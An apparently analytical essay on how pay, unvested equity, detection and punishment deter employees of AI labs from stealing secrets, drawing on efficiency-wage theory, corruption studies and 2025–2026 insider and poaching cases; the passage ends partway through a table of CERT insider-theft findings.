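Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, studied what happens when every employer pays a premium to deter shirking, which is a milder way of cheating an employer than theft. If a dismissed worker could immediately get an equally good job, dismissal would be no punishment, so each firm tries to pay more than the going wage. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage. Once all firms have raised their pay, none pays more than the others. In their model the remaining deterrent is unemployment, because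 firms hire fewer people at the higher wage and a dismissed worker has to wait for a new job.

AI labs compete for the same people, so a large salary at one lab may include only a small premium over what the others would pay. A researcher fired from OpenAI for missing deadlines might earn about as much at Meta, but one fired for theft probably would not, at least if Meta knew the reason. Shapiro and Stiglitz leave out this kind of stigma by assuming that all workers are identical, but they acknowledge that it could discipline workers even with full employment.

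An employer can also create the bond by deferring part of the worker's pay. Lazear (1983), in *Pensions as Severance Pay*, restates his argument from 1979 and 1981, in which the firm pays workers less than they produce early in their careers and more than they produce later. The worker in effect lends the firm money and gets it back only by behaving well, because anyone dismissed for too little effort loses the high later salary and perhaps some of the pension.

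This arrangement does not deter new recruits, who have no withheld pay to lose yet. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) compares withheld pay to a trust fund, which deters shirking only once it exceeds the gain from shirking divided by the chance of detection. Equity grants avoid this problem because the company promises all of the shares on the first day. Dana, the engineer with 100,000 units, had $2 million to lose as soon as she started. After two and a half years, with 37,500 units unvested and the share price at $80, she had $3 million to lose. A rising share price can hide the fall in unvested units for a while, but without a further grant she would have none left to lose at the end of the fourth year.

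Equity also avoids some of the problems with cash deposits, which employers almost never demand. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) considers why. Many recruits could not afford a large deposit, but they could pay something, so lack of cash does not fully explain why deposits are so rare. Workers also resent being treated as suspects, and they may fear that the firm will invent an offence and keep the money. American courts refuse to enforce contract penalties that exceed the harm done, but they have traditionally let firms fire people even when the lost future pay exceeds that harm. Unvested equity works much like an unvested pension, which Dickens and colleagues regard as the most natural form of bond through deferred pay, although the law limits how long a firm can leave a pension unvested.

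### The deterrence condition

One inequality combines these ideas. Suppose an employee could steal a secret and gain *B* from it. Let *U* be the value of unvested equity, *R* the future pay above what the next best job would offer, *F* the money value of the punishment (fines, damages, prison and disgrace), and *p* the chance of getting caught. Assume for now that the employee is risk-neutral, valuing a 10% chance of $1 million at $100,000, and does not keep *B* if caught.

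Honest employees keep *U* + *R*. Thieves have a probability 1 − *p* of keeping *U* + *R* and gaining *B* as well, and a probability *p* of losing all of it and suffering *F*. Honesty is therefore the better choice when

*U* + *R* > (1 − *p*)(*U* + *R* + *B*) − *pF*

Subtracting (1 − *p*)(*U* + *R*) from both sides and adding *pF* gives

*p*(*U* + *R* + *F*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

The left side is the thief's expected loss, and the right side is the expected gain. Vested shares do not appear because the employee ordinarily keeps them in either case. Dividing by 1 − *p* gives a break-even gain of (*U* + *R* + *F*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). Theft is profitable only if the gain exceeds this amount. If *U* and *F* are zero, the condition reduces to Becker and Stigler's formula for bribes.

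The table applies it to an invented researcher. The figures are in millions of dollars, apart from *p*.

| Situation | *U* | *R* | *F* | *p* | Break-even gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large unvested grant | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.30 | 6.4 |
| Most of the grant has vested | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| Large grant, weak detection | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Large grant, strong detection | 6 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 | 135 |

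Cutting unvested equity to a sixth of its original value lowers the break-even gain by a third (second row), while cutting the chance of detection to a sixth lowers it by almost nine-tenths (third row). Detection has the larger effect because equity is only one of three things the thief might lose, while the chance of detection applies to all three and also determines how likely the thief is to collect. If a company with weak detection gave this researcher another $6 million in unvested shares, the break-even gain would rise from $0.8 million to $1.1 million. Doubling the chance of detection to 10% instead would raise it to $1.7 million.

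A company could in theory make up for poor detection with an enormous bond. Becker recognised that catching offenders costs money and that harsher punishment can sometimes substitute for it. Dickens and colleagues show that in the simplest version of the theory, where bonds can be of any size, a firm should spend nothing on watching its staff. But real firms do spend money on this. Dickens and colleagues cite the Bank of America, which in the mid-1980s used 20 people and about $1 million a year to keep track of 3,500 employees in its credit card division. The required bond also becomes impractically large when detection is unlikely. If the invented researcher had a 1% chance of being caught, deterring a gain of $6.4 million would require the researcher to have about $640 million at stake.

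The chance of detecting theft may also depend on how other employees behave. Olken describes a model in which each corrupt official is less likely to be caught as corruption spreads. In this model, an organisation can settle into either honest or corrupt habits, and a temporary crackdown can have lasting effects. An AI lab could have a milder form of this problem without any corruption if many engineers copy code to personal devices for convenience, because a copy made for a rival would be hard to distinguish from the rest.

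The break-even gain is sensitive to two assumptions. One is that a thief who is caught loses the payment. In Becker's formula, a convicted offender keeps the gain, and a thief might manage this by having the buyer pay in advance into an account abroad. If the thief keeps the payment, the condition becomes *p*(*U* + *R* + *F*) > *B*, and the researcher in the first row would break even at $4.5 million instead of $6.4 million.

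The condition also assumes that an honest employee will not lose *U* or *R*. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that an employer gains from seizing a bond, so it has an incentive to accuse workers falsely or dismiss them just before they collect their deferred pay. Concern for its reputation only partly restrains the employer, because recruits often cannot tell which earlier dismissals were fair. Suppose the researcher believes that even honest staff have a 10% chance of losing *U* and *R* this way, compared with 30% for a thief. Theft then adds only 20 percentage points to the risk, and the break-even gain falls to $5 million. A lab that gets a reputation for cheating people out of their shares therefore weakens its own deterrent, apart from any resentment it causes.

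### Employees who have decided to leave

An employee who is about to resign will lose their unvested equity and premium pay whether or not they steal. *U* and *R* therefore drop out of the condition, and only *F* deters. For the researcher with a 30% chance of getting caught, the break-even gain falls from $6.4 million to about $2.1 million when the decision to leave becomes final. Employees normally still have access to the secrets after that, until the notice period ends or the company cuts it off.

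Shapiro and Stiglitz reach the same result for shirking. The more likely workers are to leave for other reasons, the higher the wage needed to keep them from shirking, since a worker who has to leave anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". Deterrence also weakens before a researcher has decided to leave. If the researcher thinks there is an even chance of leaving soon, only half of *U* and *R* is at stake, and the break-even gain is $4.3 million. The company may not know that anything has changed, because people usually look for jobs in private.

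The leaver's past pay makes no difference to this calculation. Brezis and Weiss (1997) make a similar point about government regulators, whose salary cannot influence their decisions if they will receive it whatever they do. The prospect of a well-paid job in the regulated industry can influence them, and may amount to an implicit bribe. But such a job doesn't prove corruption, because what regulators learn about the industry makes them more productive there than elsewhere. Labs similarly can't easily tell whether a rival's generous offer is for the researcher's skill, the secrets or both.

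The $2.1 million figure may still be too high, because it assumes that everyone the lab catches suffers the full punishment. A lab can dismiss someone on strong suspicion, but prison requires a conviction, and damages require a judgment or a settlement. If the chance of prison or damages were 10% instead of 30%, and the leaver lost nothing otherwise, the break-even gain would be less than $0.6 million.

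A new job may again increase what a leaver stands to lose. Leavers who join another company usually receive a new grant, sometimes including an equity buyout to replace what they gave up, and they could lose all of it if the theft came to light. How much this deters them depends on whether the new employer would dismiss them. An employer that knew nothing of the theft and feared a lawsuit probably would, but one that had asked for the material would have less reason to. Someone who plans to found a company has no new employer to dismiss them, though investors might withdraw.

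### Thieves who stay

Unvested equity deters theft only if the employee expects to lose the equity by stealing. An undetected thief keeps receiving shares and so has a strong reason to stay at the company.

Suppose someone offers the researcher in the first row $8 million for a secret. Staying honest is worth $10 million, the sum of *U* and *R*. Stealing the secret and staying is worth $11.1 million on average, after allowing for a 30% chance of getting caught. If resigning immediately after the theft reduced that chance to 10%, stealing and leaving would still be worth only $6.7 million on average, because the researcher would be certain to lose the $10 million. At this price, the bond is too small to deter the theft, but it gives the researcher a reason to stay at the lab afterward.

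This is awkward for a lab, because a thief who stays also keeps access to newer secrets. Aldrich Ames remained at the CIA for nine years after he first approached the Soviet Union, although he had no shares to wait for. But repeated thefts are riskier. If each had an independent 30% chance of detection, the chance of completing three undetected would be about 34%. The prospect of further thefts may also make a thief more cautious today. Olken calls this the golden goose effect, after a study of an Indian employment programme in which officials stole less in one way when another way became more profitable. In the condition, *R* includes the income that a thief expects from later thefts.

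The bond also does little to stop someone who has started stealing from taking more. Dickens and colleagues mention an old objection to harsh penalties, that if the punishment for stealing $10 is death, the thief might as well take $10,000. They doubt that this matters much to a firm that can demand a bond of any size. But a lab's bond is limited to the employee's unvested equity and expected earnings. Someone who has already copied enough code to lose everything puts no more equity at risk by copying the model weights too. The second theft carries a greater expected penalty only if it raises the chance of detection or the courts would punish it more heavily.

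### What money is worth to people who already have a lot

So far we have assumed that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Most people would say that an extra $5 million matters less to someone who already has $20 million than to someone who has $1 million. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which equal percentage changes in wealth matter equally. Doubling wealth from $1 million to $2 million then matters as much as doubling it from $20 million to $40 million.

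If utility is logarithmic in wealth, a gain of $5 million is worth about eight times as much to a person with $1 million as to a person with $20 million. The gain multiplies the first person's wealth by 6 and the second's by 1.25, and the natural logarithms of these numbers are 1.79 and 0.22.

Wealth makes a bribe less attractive, which seems to support the idea that rich employees are hard to bribe, but it also reduces the fear of losing a given unvested grant by almost as much. Suppose both people also have $6 million in unvested shares. If they lose the shares, the poorer one's wealth falls from $7 million to $1 million and the richer one's from $26 million to $20 million. On a logarithmic scale, that loss is more than seven times as large for the poorer person.

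Wealth doesn't make prison or disgrace less painful in this way. A year in prison takes a year from anyone's life, and a rich person misses more comforts and opportunities during it. Becker observes that a prison sentence of a given length generally has a higher monetary cost for people who could earn more outside. Disgrace may also hurt a well-known researcher more than an obscure one, who has less reputation to lose.

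Suppose two people, one with $1 million and the other with $20 million, are about to resign, so only punishment deters them. Each would find punishment as bad as losing half their wealth, and each has a 30% chance of getting caught. They break even when 0.7 × ln(1 + *B*/*W*) = 0.3 × ln 2, where *B* is the gain from theft, *W* is wealth and ln is the natural logarithm. The solution is a gain of about 35% of wealth, so the first person would need more than about $350,000 to be tempted, and the second would need more than about $6.9 million.

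Vested shares, which did not appear in the risk-neutral condition, now matter a great deal. They make a bribe less valuable to the employee without making prison less unpleasant, and this effect remains when the employee decides to leave. Courts can also take vested wealth through damages, whereas there is little point in suing someone who has nothing. Vested wealth may be the best economic reason to expect rich employees to resist bribes.

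The exact ratio of eight assumes logarithmic utility, which may not describe every employee. Someone with $20 million in shares that they cannot sell may value cash more like a person with $1 million. Someone who compares themselves with colleagues who have $100 million may not feel rich. Logarithmic utility also implies that people dislike risk, and thieves may not. Becker cites early studies of seven American felonies in which offenders responded more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his theory means that they like risk. People who gave up safe jobs to join an AI start-up for its shares may not be especially cautious either.

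### Conscience, grievance and mistaken odds

Most employees with access to valuable secrets presumably never calculate what they could get for them. Many would refuse because they think stealing is wrong, believe in the company's work or would be ashamed to betray their colleagues. Becker puts such things into a catch-all term for everything other than the chance and size of punishment, including a person's willingness to break the law. It is more useful here to give them their own symbol. If the discomfort of being a thief is equivalent to losing *H* dollars, the condition becomes

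*p*(*U* + *R* + *F*) + *H* > (1 − *p*)*B*

*H* applies in full whatever the chance of detection, because people know what they have done even if nobody else finds out. At a 30% chance of detection, $1 million of *H* deters as much as $3.3 million of unvested equity. At 5%, it deters as much as $20 million. *H* also still deters people who have decided to resign. If *H* were $10 million, the departing researcher would break even at about $16.4 million instead of $2.1 million. No one can measure *H* this precisely, and some people would not steal for any sum.

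Pay can also affect *H*. Dickens and colleagues argue that a firm that relies on threats may offend the honest majority and lose goodwill that prevented more theft than the threats did. A generous grant might increase employees' loyalty, while a contract full of forfeiture terms might reduce it, even if both put the same amount of money at risk.

*H* can also be negative. Earl Pitts wanted to hurt the FBI, so for him the damage was part of the reward. The Myerses spied for Cuba without pay, so the monetary part of *B* was zero. A large enough bond might still have deterred people like them, but the break-even gain isn't a useful measure for someone who would do it for free.

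The condition also depends on the employee's estimate of *p*, which may be badly wrong. If the true chance of detection is 30% but the researcher believes it is 5%, the researcher will act as if the break-even gain were $0.8 million, and the company's better security will not deter anyone until it catches someone. Michael Tobias, the sailor who telephoned the Secret Service, apparently did not estimate his chances carefully.

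## Do people who are paid more steal less?

Higher pay seems to reduce theft in some workplaces, mostly those where thieves run a real risk of getting caught. AI labs have published no data that could be used to compare theft among their better-paid and worse-paid staff. The evidence comes from studies of hospital buyers, civil servants, traffic police, factory workers, shop assistants and chief executives, and the results are mixed.

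*Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) reviews the research on public officials. Theory and controlled experiments mostly suggest that better-paid officials are less corrupt, but studies of real governments have mixed results. Of the 27 it cites, ten found less corruption where pay was higher, four found more, nine found no significant relationship, and four found that the direction of the relationship depended on the circumstances.

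### Wages and audits

Some of this disagreement may come from differences in detection. In 1996 Buenos Aires began a crackdown on corruption in its public hospitals. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) studied the prices that the hospitals paid for basic supplies. These goods were the same whoever sold them, so an unusually high price suggested that someone was taking a cut. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then gradually rose but stayed 10% below their level before the crackdown.

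Wages made no difference to prices in the first phase, when auditing was most intense. In the last phase, when auditing had settled at an intermediate level, a 10% higher wage was associated with prices at least 2% lower.

Becker and Stigler's formula for bribes predicts this pattern. Suppose a buyer's job pays $10,000 more than the next best one. If the chance of detection is 90%, that premium deters bribes up to $90,000. Even a much smaller premium would then be enough for most hospital contracts. If the chance is 1%, the same premium deters only bribes below about $101. Pay matters most between these extremes. But the prices are an imperfect measure of corruption, because a buyer who knows that auditors are watching may also bargain harder, and some of the 15% may have been waste rather than theft.

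U4, an anti-corruption research centre, concludes from research on Latin American hospitals, including this study, that raising wages is likely to be ineffective where officials generally go unpunished. It says governments do better to combine raises with audits and prosecution.

The Hong Kong study by Bris and colleagues is much larger. It covers 90 government departments between 1974 and 2019, with 41,540 complaints from the public, 2,196 prosecutions and 933 convictions. All the departments were under the same courts and anti-corruption commission, so the researchers could compare them without also comparing legal systems. Some jobs offer more chances to take bribes, and the researchers adjusted for this by counting how often the commission had advised each department on its procedures.

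A 10% increase in a department's average salary led to 2% fewer prosecutions, 10–18% fewer convictions and a 4–5% fall in the total value of bribes one to three years later. Convictions fell much more than prosecutions, though the two should fall by similar proportions if better pay simply made officials more honest. Perhaps better-paid officials were also harder to convict, in which case the fall in convictions overstates the fall in corruption. Convictions were also rare, at about one per department every three years.

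The relationship between pay and corruption disappeared in the years just before and after Hong Kong's return to China in 1997. Enforcement did not weaken, but various indicators suggest that the public feared it would. The relationship returned once people saw that enforcement had not changed. This is some of the best evidence that deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught, whatever the actual likelihood.

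Comparisons between countries are less informative. *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation* (Van Rijckeghem and Weder, 2001) found less corruption in developing countries that paid their civil servants better. Later researchers have cited it on both sides of the argument, and Bris and colleagues list it among studies that found no significant relationship. Even a firm correlation would not show that low pay causes corruption, since a corrupt government may lack the money to pay its staff properly, or may deliberately underpay them because it expects them to live on bribes. *Money matters*, a more recent study of public-sector wages, adds that the most-cited comparisons rely on decades-old data, cover few countries or include only senior officials' pay. It also considers separately the simplest reason low pay might cause corruption, which is that people who cannot survive on their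 wages have to find another income.

That reason hardly applies to an AI lab. *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), an earlier International Monetary Fund paper, makes a more relevant distinction between two theories of why officials take bribes. In the first, they take bribes because they feel underpaid, so wages matter a great deal. In the second, the deterrence theory, wages are secondary because the potential bribes are far larger than any salary. The paper's tests could not tell which theory was right. The deterrence theory, if it is right, fits AI labs even better than customs houses, given what model weights might be worth.

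### A pay rise that backfired

In July 2010 Ghana doubled the salaries of its police, partly to stop them from taking bribes on the roads. Other officials received no comparable rise. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, in *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, studied what happened along the highway from the Ghanaian port of Tema to Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. Between 2006 and 2012, the drivers of 2,147 trucks recorded more than 47,000 stops, noting which service the official belonged to, how long the stop took and what they paid.

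The researchers compared the change in police bribes after the pay rise with the change in bribes taken by Ghana's customs officers, whose pay had not doubled. For example, if police bribes had risen by 35 cents and customs bribes by ten, the pay rise might explain the extra 25 cents.

Relative to customs officers, the police spent 19% longer arguing for each bribe and took 25–28% more at each stop, an increase of about a quarter of a dollar. They also let trucks go without paying more often, at 19% of police stops after the pay rise compared with 10% before. But they stopped trucks 8% more often, so drivers paid about as many police bribes as before, and the bribes were larger. A comparison with officers in Burkina Faso gave similar results.

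Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang urge some caution about the size of the bribes, because over the longer period police bribes may already have been rising faster than customs bribes. Even if they were, doubling salaries would not have reduced them. The study also covers only trucks whose papers were in order, about a third of long-haul traffic, and drivers without proper papers probably paid more.

Ghana did not strengthen enforcement when it raised police salaries. Doubling the value of a job does not deter someone who has no fear of losing it, so the theory can explain why bribes did not fall, but it cannot easily explain why they rose. The researchers favor the explanation that people judge their income against a target, and that the pay rise raised this target. They credit the idea to Kofi, an Accra taxi driver, who told them that the pay rise had made policemen more important, so they now needed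 the income of important people. Officers' relatives may also have asked for more money once they heard about the pay rise.

If Kofi was right, an employer cannot assume that a large enough salary will satisfy everyone, because people may want more after each rise.

### Feeling underpaid

Pay can also affect theft when the amount at stake barely changes. Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990) studied three American factories owned by one manufacturer. After losing some large contracts, the company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of them. At one, management explained the reasons at length, expressed regret and answered questions. At the other, it announced the cut in a short meeting with little explanation. The third factory kept its normal pay and served as a comparison.

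Greenberg measured theft by the share of tools and supplies that the company could not account for. Theft rose at both factories during the pay cut, but considerably more at the one where management had given little explanation. It fell back when normal pay resumed.

A 15% cut for ten weeks comes to about 3% of a year's pay, so keeping the job was worth nearly as much as before, and the deterrence theory would predict only a tiny increase in theft. The size of the cut also can't explain the difference between the two factories, because both groups lost the same percentage. The obvious explanation is that workers who felt cheated took something back, and that fewer felt cheated when they understood the reason for the cut. But there was only one factory in each group, so some other difference, such as a laxer storekeeper, could account for part of the result. Missing stock also doesn't show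 who took it, or whether a few people stole a lot or many stole a little.

*Can Wages Buy Honesty?* (Clara Xiaoling Chen and Tatiana Sandino, 2012) studied ordinary differences in pay rather than a sudden cut. Using two datasets on American convenience stores, it compared each store's wages with what nearby competitors paid similar workers. Stores that paid relatively well lost less stock and cash, after allowing for differences in staff, supervision and neighbourhood. These stores also had less theft by employees acting together.

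This has at least three possible explanations. Workers who earn more than they could elsewhere have more to lose, as efficiency-wage theory holds. They may also feel fairly treated, or the better-paying stores may attract more honest applicants. The finding about collusion suggests that pay can also affect what colleagues will tolerate in each other. A lab would benefit from that too, since a colleague may notice an unusual download before the security team does.

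On all three readings, relative pay matters more than absolute pay. A salary that is high by most people's standards may seem unremarkable to an AI researcher whose friends at other labs earn the same, and insulting if those friends earn twice as much.

### Small thefts and large ones

The percentages in these studies do not transfer to AI labs. The average bribe in the Ghanaian data was just under a dollar, and a driver paid about 27 of them on each trip. Officials who take bribes that often can adjust the amount and frequency when their pay changes, and researchers can measure the result. Someone who copies a lab's model weights may steal only once. If a lab expected one such theft every ten years and higher pay cut the risk by 15%, it would then expect one about every twelve years, and no one could detect the improvement.

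A lab employee also faces a different balance between pay and temptation from a Ghanaian officer, who risked a salary for a dollar. The employee might risk a fortune for a larger one. Bris and colleagues derive from Becker and Stigler's formula that a better-paid official has more to lose and so demands a larger bribe. Small corrupt deals are then not worth doing, but large ones can still go ahead. Having fewer deals helps a licensing office that handles thousands of applications, but it helps a lab less, because the lab could lose most of its advantage in a single theft.

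The importance of detection probably carries over to AI labs. It appeared in two very different cities, and the reasoning behind it does not depend on the size of the theft. The evidence on fairness is harder to apply. Rich people can feel cheated too, but taking a spanner home after a pay cut is very different from selling a company's most valuable secret, and the factory workers may have thought they were taking what they were owed. A resentful researcher may be more likely to keep a folder of old code when resigning than to look for a foreign buyer.

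### Executives and accounting fraud

Research on accounting fraud at least concerns people who are already rich. Its results conflict and depend partly on the kind of equity the executives held.

*Is There a Link between Executive Equity Incentives and Accounting Fraud?* (Merle Erickson, Michelle Hanlon and Edward Maydew, 2006) compared companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused of accounting fraud with companies it had not, and found no consistent evidence that executives at the accused companies had stronger equity incentives. But *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting* (Natasha Burns and Simi Kedia, 2006) found that chief executives whose stock options gained more from a rise in the share price were more likely to misreport results. Shares, restricted stock, salary and bonuses made no significant difference. Burns and Kedia argue that options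 limit the executive's loss if the fraud is discovered, because an option can lose no more than its full value.

In *Managerial Incentives and Corporate Fraud* (2009), Shane Johnson, Harley Ryan and Yisong Tian distinguished shares that executives could sell from shares they could not. Fraud was more likely where executives had large holdings of unrestricted stock, but restricted stock and unvested options were not associated with more fraud. An executive who inflates the share price can profit by selling before the fraud is discovered, but cannot sell shares that have not vested. The result is encouraging for the idea that unvested equity keeps people honest, although it does not show that restricted shares prevented any fraud.

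In *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities* (2010), Christopher Armstrong, Alan Jagolinzer and David Larcker challenged earlier findings that accounting irregularities were more common when chief executives had more equity. Companies that grant a lot of equity tend to differ from others in size, growth and complexity, and any of these could also affect the accounts. The researchers matched chief executives whose companies were similar in such ways. They found no evidence that more equity went with more irregularities, and some evidence that it went with fewer.

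The disagreement is therefore about whether equity makes rich people more likely to commit fraud, less likely, or neither. No side disputes that some executives with large fortunes commit fraud, so wealth alone clearly doesn't remove financial temptation.

Accounting fraud differs from theft at AI labs in one important way. It raises the value of the executive's own shares, at least for a while, so equity supplies part of the motive. An engineer who sells model weights gains nothing on their shares, and may lose a good deal if the theft damages the company. The worrying results about options and unrestricted stock are therefore weak evidence that equity encourages the theft of secrets. They are more relevant to an employee tempted to hide a model's failure until a lock-up ends.

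### Betting on company secrets

The most direct evidence about money and confidential information at AI companies comes from prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. Early in 2026 Fidji Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, told staff that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with markets such as Polymarket. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report in *Wired*, says that OpenAI did not name the employee or give any details of the trades. There is also no public information about the employee's salary or equity.

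According to the same report, Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 bets on OpenAI events from 60 accounts as suspicious, based on the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. In the 40 hours before OpenAI released its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, another new account bet that he would return. It won more than $16,000 and never bet again.

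Nobody has established that employees owned these accounts. The owners could also have been suppliers, investors, friends of staff or strangers who guessed correctly. If the person who won $16,000 was an employee with $2 million in unvested equity who cared only about money, the bet would have made sense only if the chance of getting caught and losing the equity was below about 0.8%. An insider who placed such a bet either thought detection was almost impossible or did not weigh the winnings against the possible loss.

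Google has a more detailed case, though it concerns search data rather than AI secrets. In May 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (2026), alleges that Spagnuolo looked up confidential data in an internal tool whose banner included "Google Confidential" in red. Under the name AlphaRaccoon, he then allegedly risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Some bets were on which people Google users had searched for most that year. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that he is also accused of trying to hide the source and ownership of the winnings.

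Spagnuolo asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. According to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026), his lawyers do not flatly deny that he made money from internal information. They argue that the bets were gambling rather than regulated financial contracts, that American law does not reach a foreigner betting on a foreign platform, and that the data had no commercial value to Google. Google has put him on leave. No ruling on the motion had emerged by early December 2026.

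If the allegations are true, Spagnuolo probably didn't act out of need. He had worked at Google since 2014 (Fortune, 2026), and someone who can bet $2.75 million is not short of money. He more likely wanted to get richer, perhaps with some of the excitement of gambling. The risk of losing his job would also have failed to deter him, though how much unvested stock he held is not public.

Betting on a secret is easier than selling it, because the employee doesn't need to copy a file or find a buyer, and can start with a small sum. It may also feel less like theft, because no competitor receives anything and the company will announce the news within days. An employee who would never sell code to a rival might therefore bet on a launch date. These cases are better evidence that well-paid technology workers may misuse information for money than that they would sell model weights. They also differ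 from two other incidents in 2026. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that in August a judge upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports that OpenAI parted ways with three researchers that autumn over their handling of sensitive information, but doesn't suggest that they traded on it.

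## When does a rival company's offer lead to theft?

An AI lab can learn how a rival trains its models by hiring the people who train them, without buying stolen files. In 2025 and 2026 the largest companies hired such people at record pay, and several lawsuits now accuse people who changed jobs of taking confidential files with them. The offers may have been large enough to tempt people to steal, or they may only have persuaded more people to leave, since a few of the people who leave any company take files.

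### What the offers were worth

In June 2025 Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Meta employees that this was misleading, because only a few people in senior roles could get that much and the total combined several kinds of payment. Neither man was neutral, since Altman wanted to keep his researchers and Bosworth had thousands of existing staff who might ask for the same.

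Press reports on particular offers, mostly from unnamed people, give more detail.

| Who received Meta's offer | Reported value | Period | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Deitke, a start-up founder aged 24 | about $250 million | four years | accepted, after refusing about $125 million | *New York Times* |
| Ruoming Pang, who led Apple's AI models team | more than $200 million | several years | accepted | Bloomberg |
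| Staff of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up | $200–500 million each | four years | nobody had accepted by late July 2025 | *Wired* |
| Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab | up to $1.5 billion | at least six years | refused, but joined Meta in October 2025 | *Wall Street Journal* |

Meta disputed the reports about Thinking Machines. The $1.5 billion was also a maximum that depended on top bonuses and an exceptional rise in Meta's share price.

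The packages combined a salary, a signing bonus and Meta stock, which was usually the largest part. Some paid out early. Deitke, for example, could reportedly receive up to $100 million in his first year, which would leave $150 million as an incentive to stay for the other three.

Dario Amodei said in July 2025 that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Amodei would not match individual offers, because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague whom Meta happened not to pick. The refusals suggest that researchers care about their colleagues and their company's purpose as well as money, but they do not prove it. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the stock market valued it at about $1.3 trillion in November 2026. Each share rose by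 less, because the company issued new ones, but some of the people who turned Meta down may have ended up richer for it.

By 2026, competition for staff had spread to people who design devices. *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes hundreds of Apple employees moving to OpenAI, which was developing its first consumer hardware.

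### How a buyout removes the cost of leaving

Suppose a rival approaches Dana after two and a half years, when she has $3 million in unvested units. It can offer her a $3 million equity buyout, in cash or its own shares, on top of the salary and grant it would give any new engineer. The buyout replaces the equity she would forfeit by leaving, so that equity no longer gives her a reason to stay.

The rival may not have to pay the whole $3 million. Dana's company is still private, and she cannot sell her shares until the next tender offer. If she values them at 30% below the official price for that reason, $2.1 million of Meta stock would satisfy her, assuming it vests on the same dates. Publicly traded companies therefore have an advantage in recruiting people from private ones.

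A buyout in unvested shares gives the recruit something to lose at the new company, but a cash buyout does so only if the contract requires repayment after an early departure or misconduct.

Very large pay packages could also encourage theft without any bribery. A company that pays someone $60 million a year will expect results soon, and the recruit may worry about disappointing it. Code, notes or test results from their last job might save months of work, so the recruit could take them without the new employer asking for them or knowing about it.

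### What a rival can learn lawfully

Many countries and American states allow some non-compete agreements, contracts that stop people from working for a competitor for a time after they leave. California, where most of the leading labs have their headquarters, voids almost all of them under section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the state has treated these agreements as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic the following Monday. English courts are more willing to enforce non-competes, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used paid ones of up to a year for some London staff.

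Employees who leave for a rival must still keep their old employer's trade secrets confidential. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not bar them from a job merely because of what they know, without evidence that they threaten to misuse it. California's courts also reject the theory of "inevitable disclosure", which holds that some people know so much about their old employer that they could not do the new job without revealing its secrets.

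Companies can also lawfully gather information in job interviews, within limits. In June 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed a suit in which xAI accused OpenAI of poaching xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin considered questions about a candidate's past projects a routine part of hiring. She reasoned that if such questions amounted to encouraging theft, employers might be liable whenever they asked about someone's previous work.

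Companies can also buy the technology and hire the people at the same time. In July 2025 Google paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a start-up that made coding software, and hired its chief executive and some of its researchers.

A company that has hired the right researcher would pay less for stolen files, because it already has most of the methods. The files would add only the details that the researcher has forgotten or never knew. Using them is also risky, because a court can order the company to stop and can award up to three times the damage if the theft was wilful. The researcher still has a reason to take the files, since rebuilding a piece of software from memory may take weeks, while copying it takes minutes.

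### Who takes files when they leave

The best evidence on thefts of this kind comes from CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues (2011), in *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property*, examined 48 cases in which an American court tried someone for stealing confidential information from an employer. They used court records and press reports, and sorted the cases into two patterns after long discussion among psychologists and security specialists.

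In 27 cases the thief was an "Entitled Independent", someone who acts mostly alone and takes material to a new job or a side business. These thieves often feel that the work belongs to them. One stole his employer's software and sold copies of it.

The other 21 cases involved an "Ambitious Leader", who recruits insiders to steal for some larger purpose, such as founding a competitor. One department head at a securities firm had his staff collect documents, sent in everyone's resignations over a weekend, and started work with all of them at a competitor the following week.

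| | Entitled Independent | Ambitious Leader | All 48 cases |
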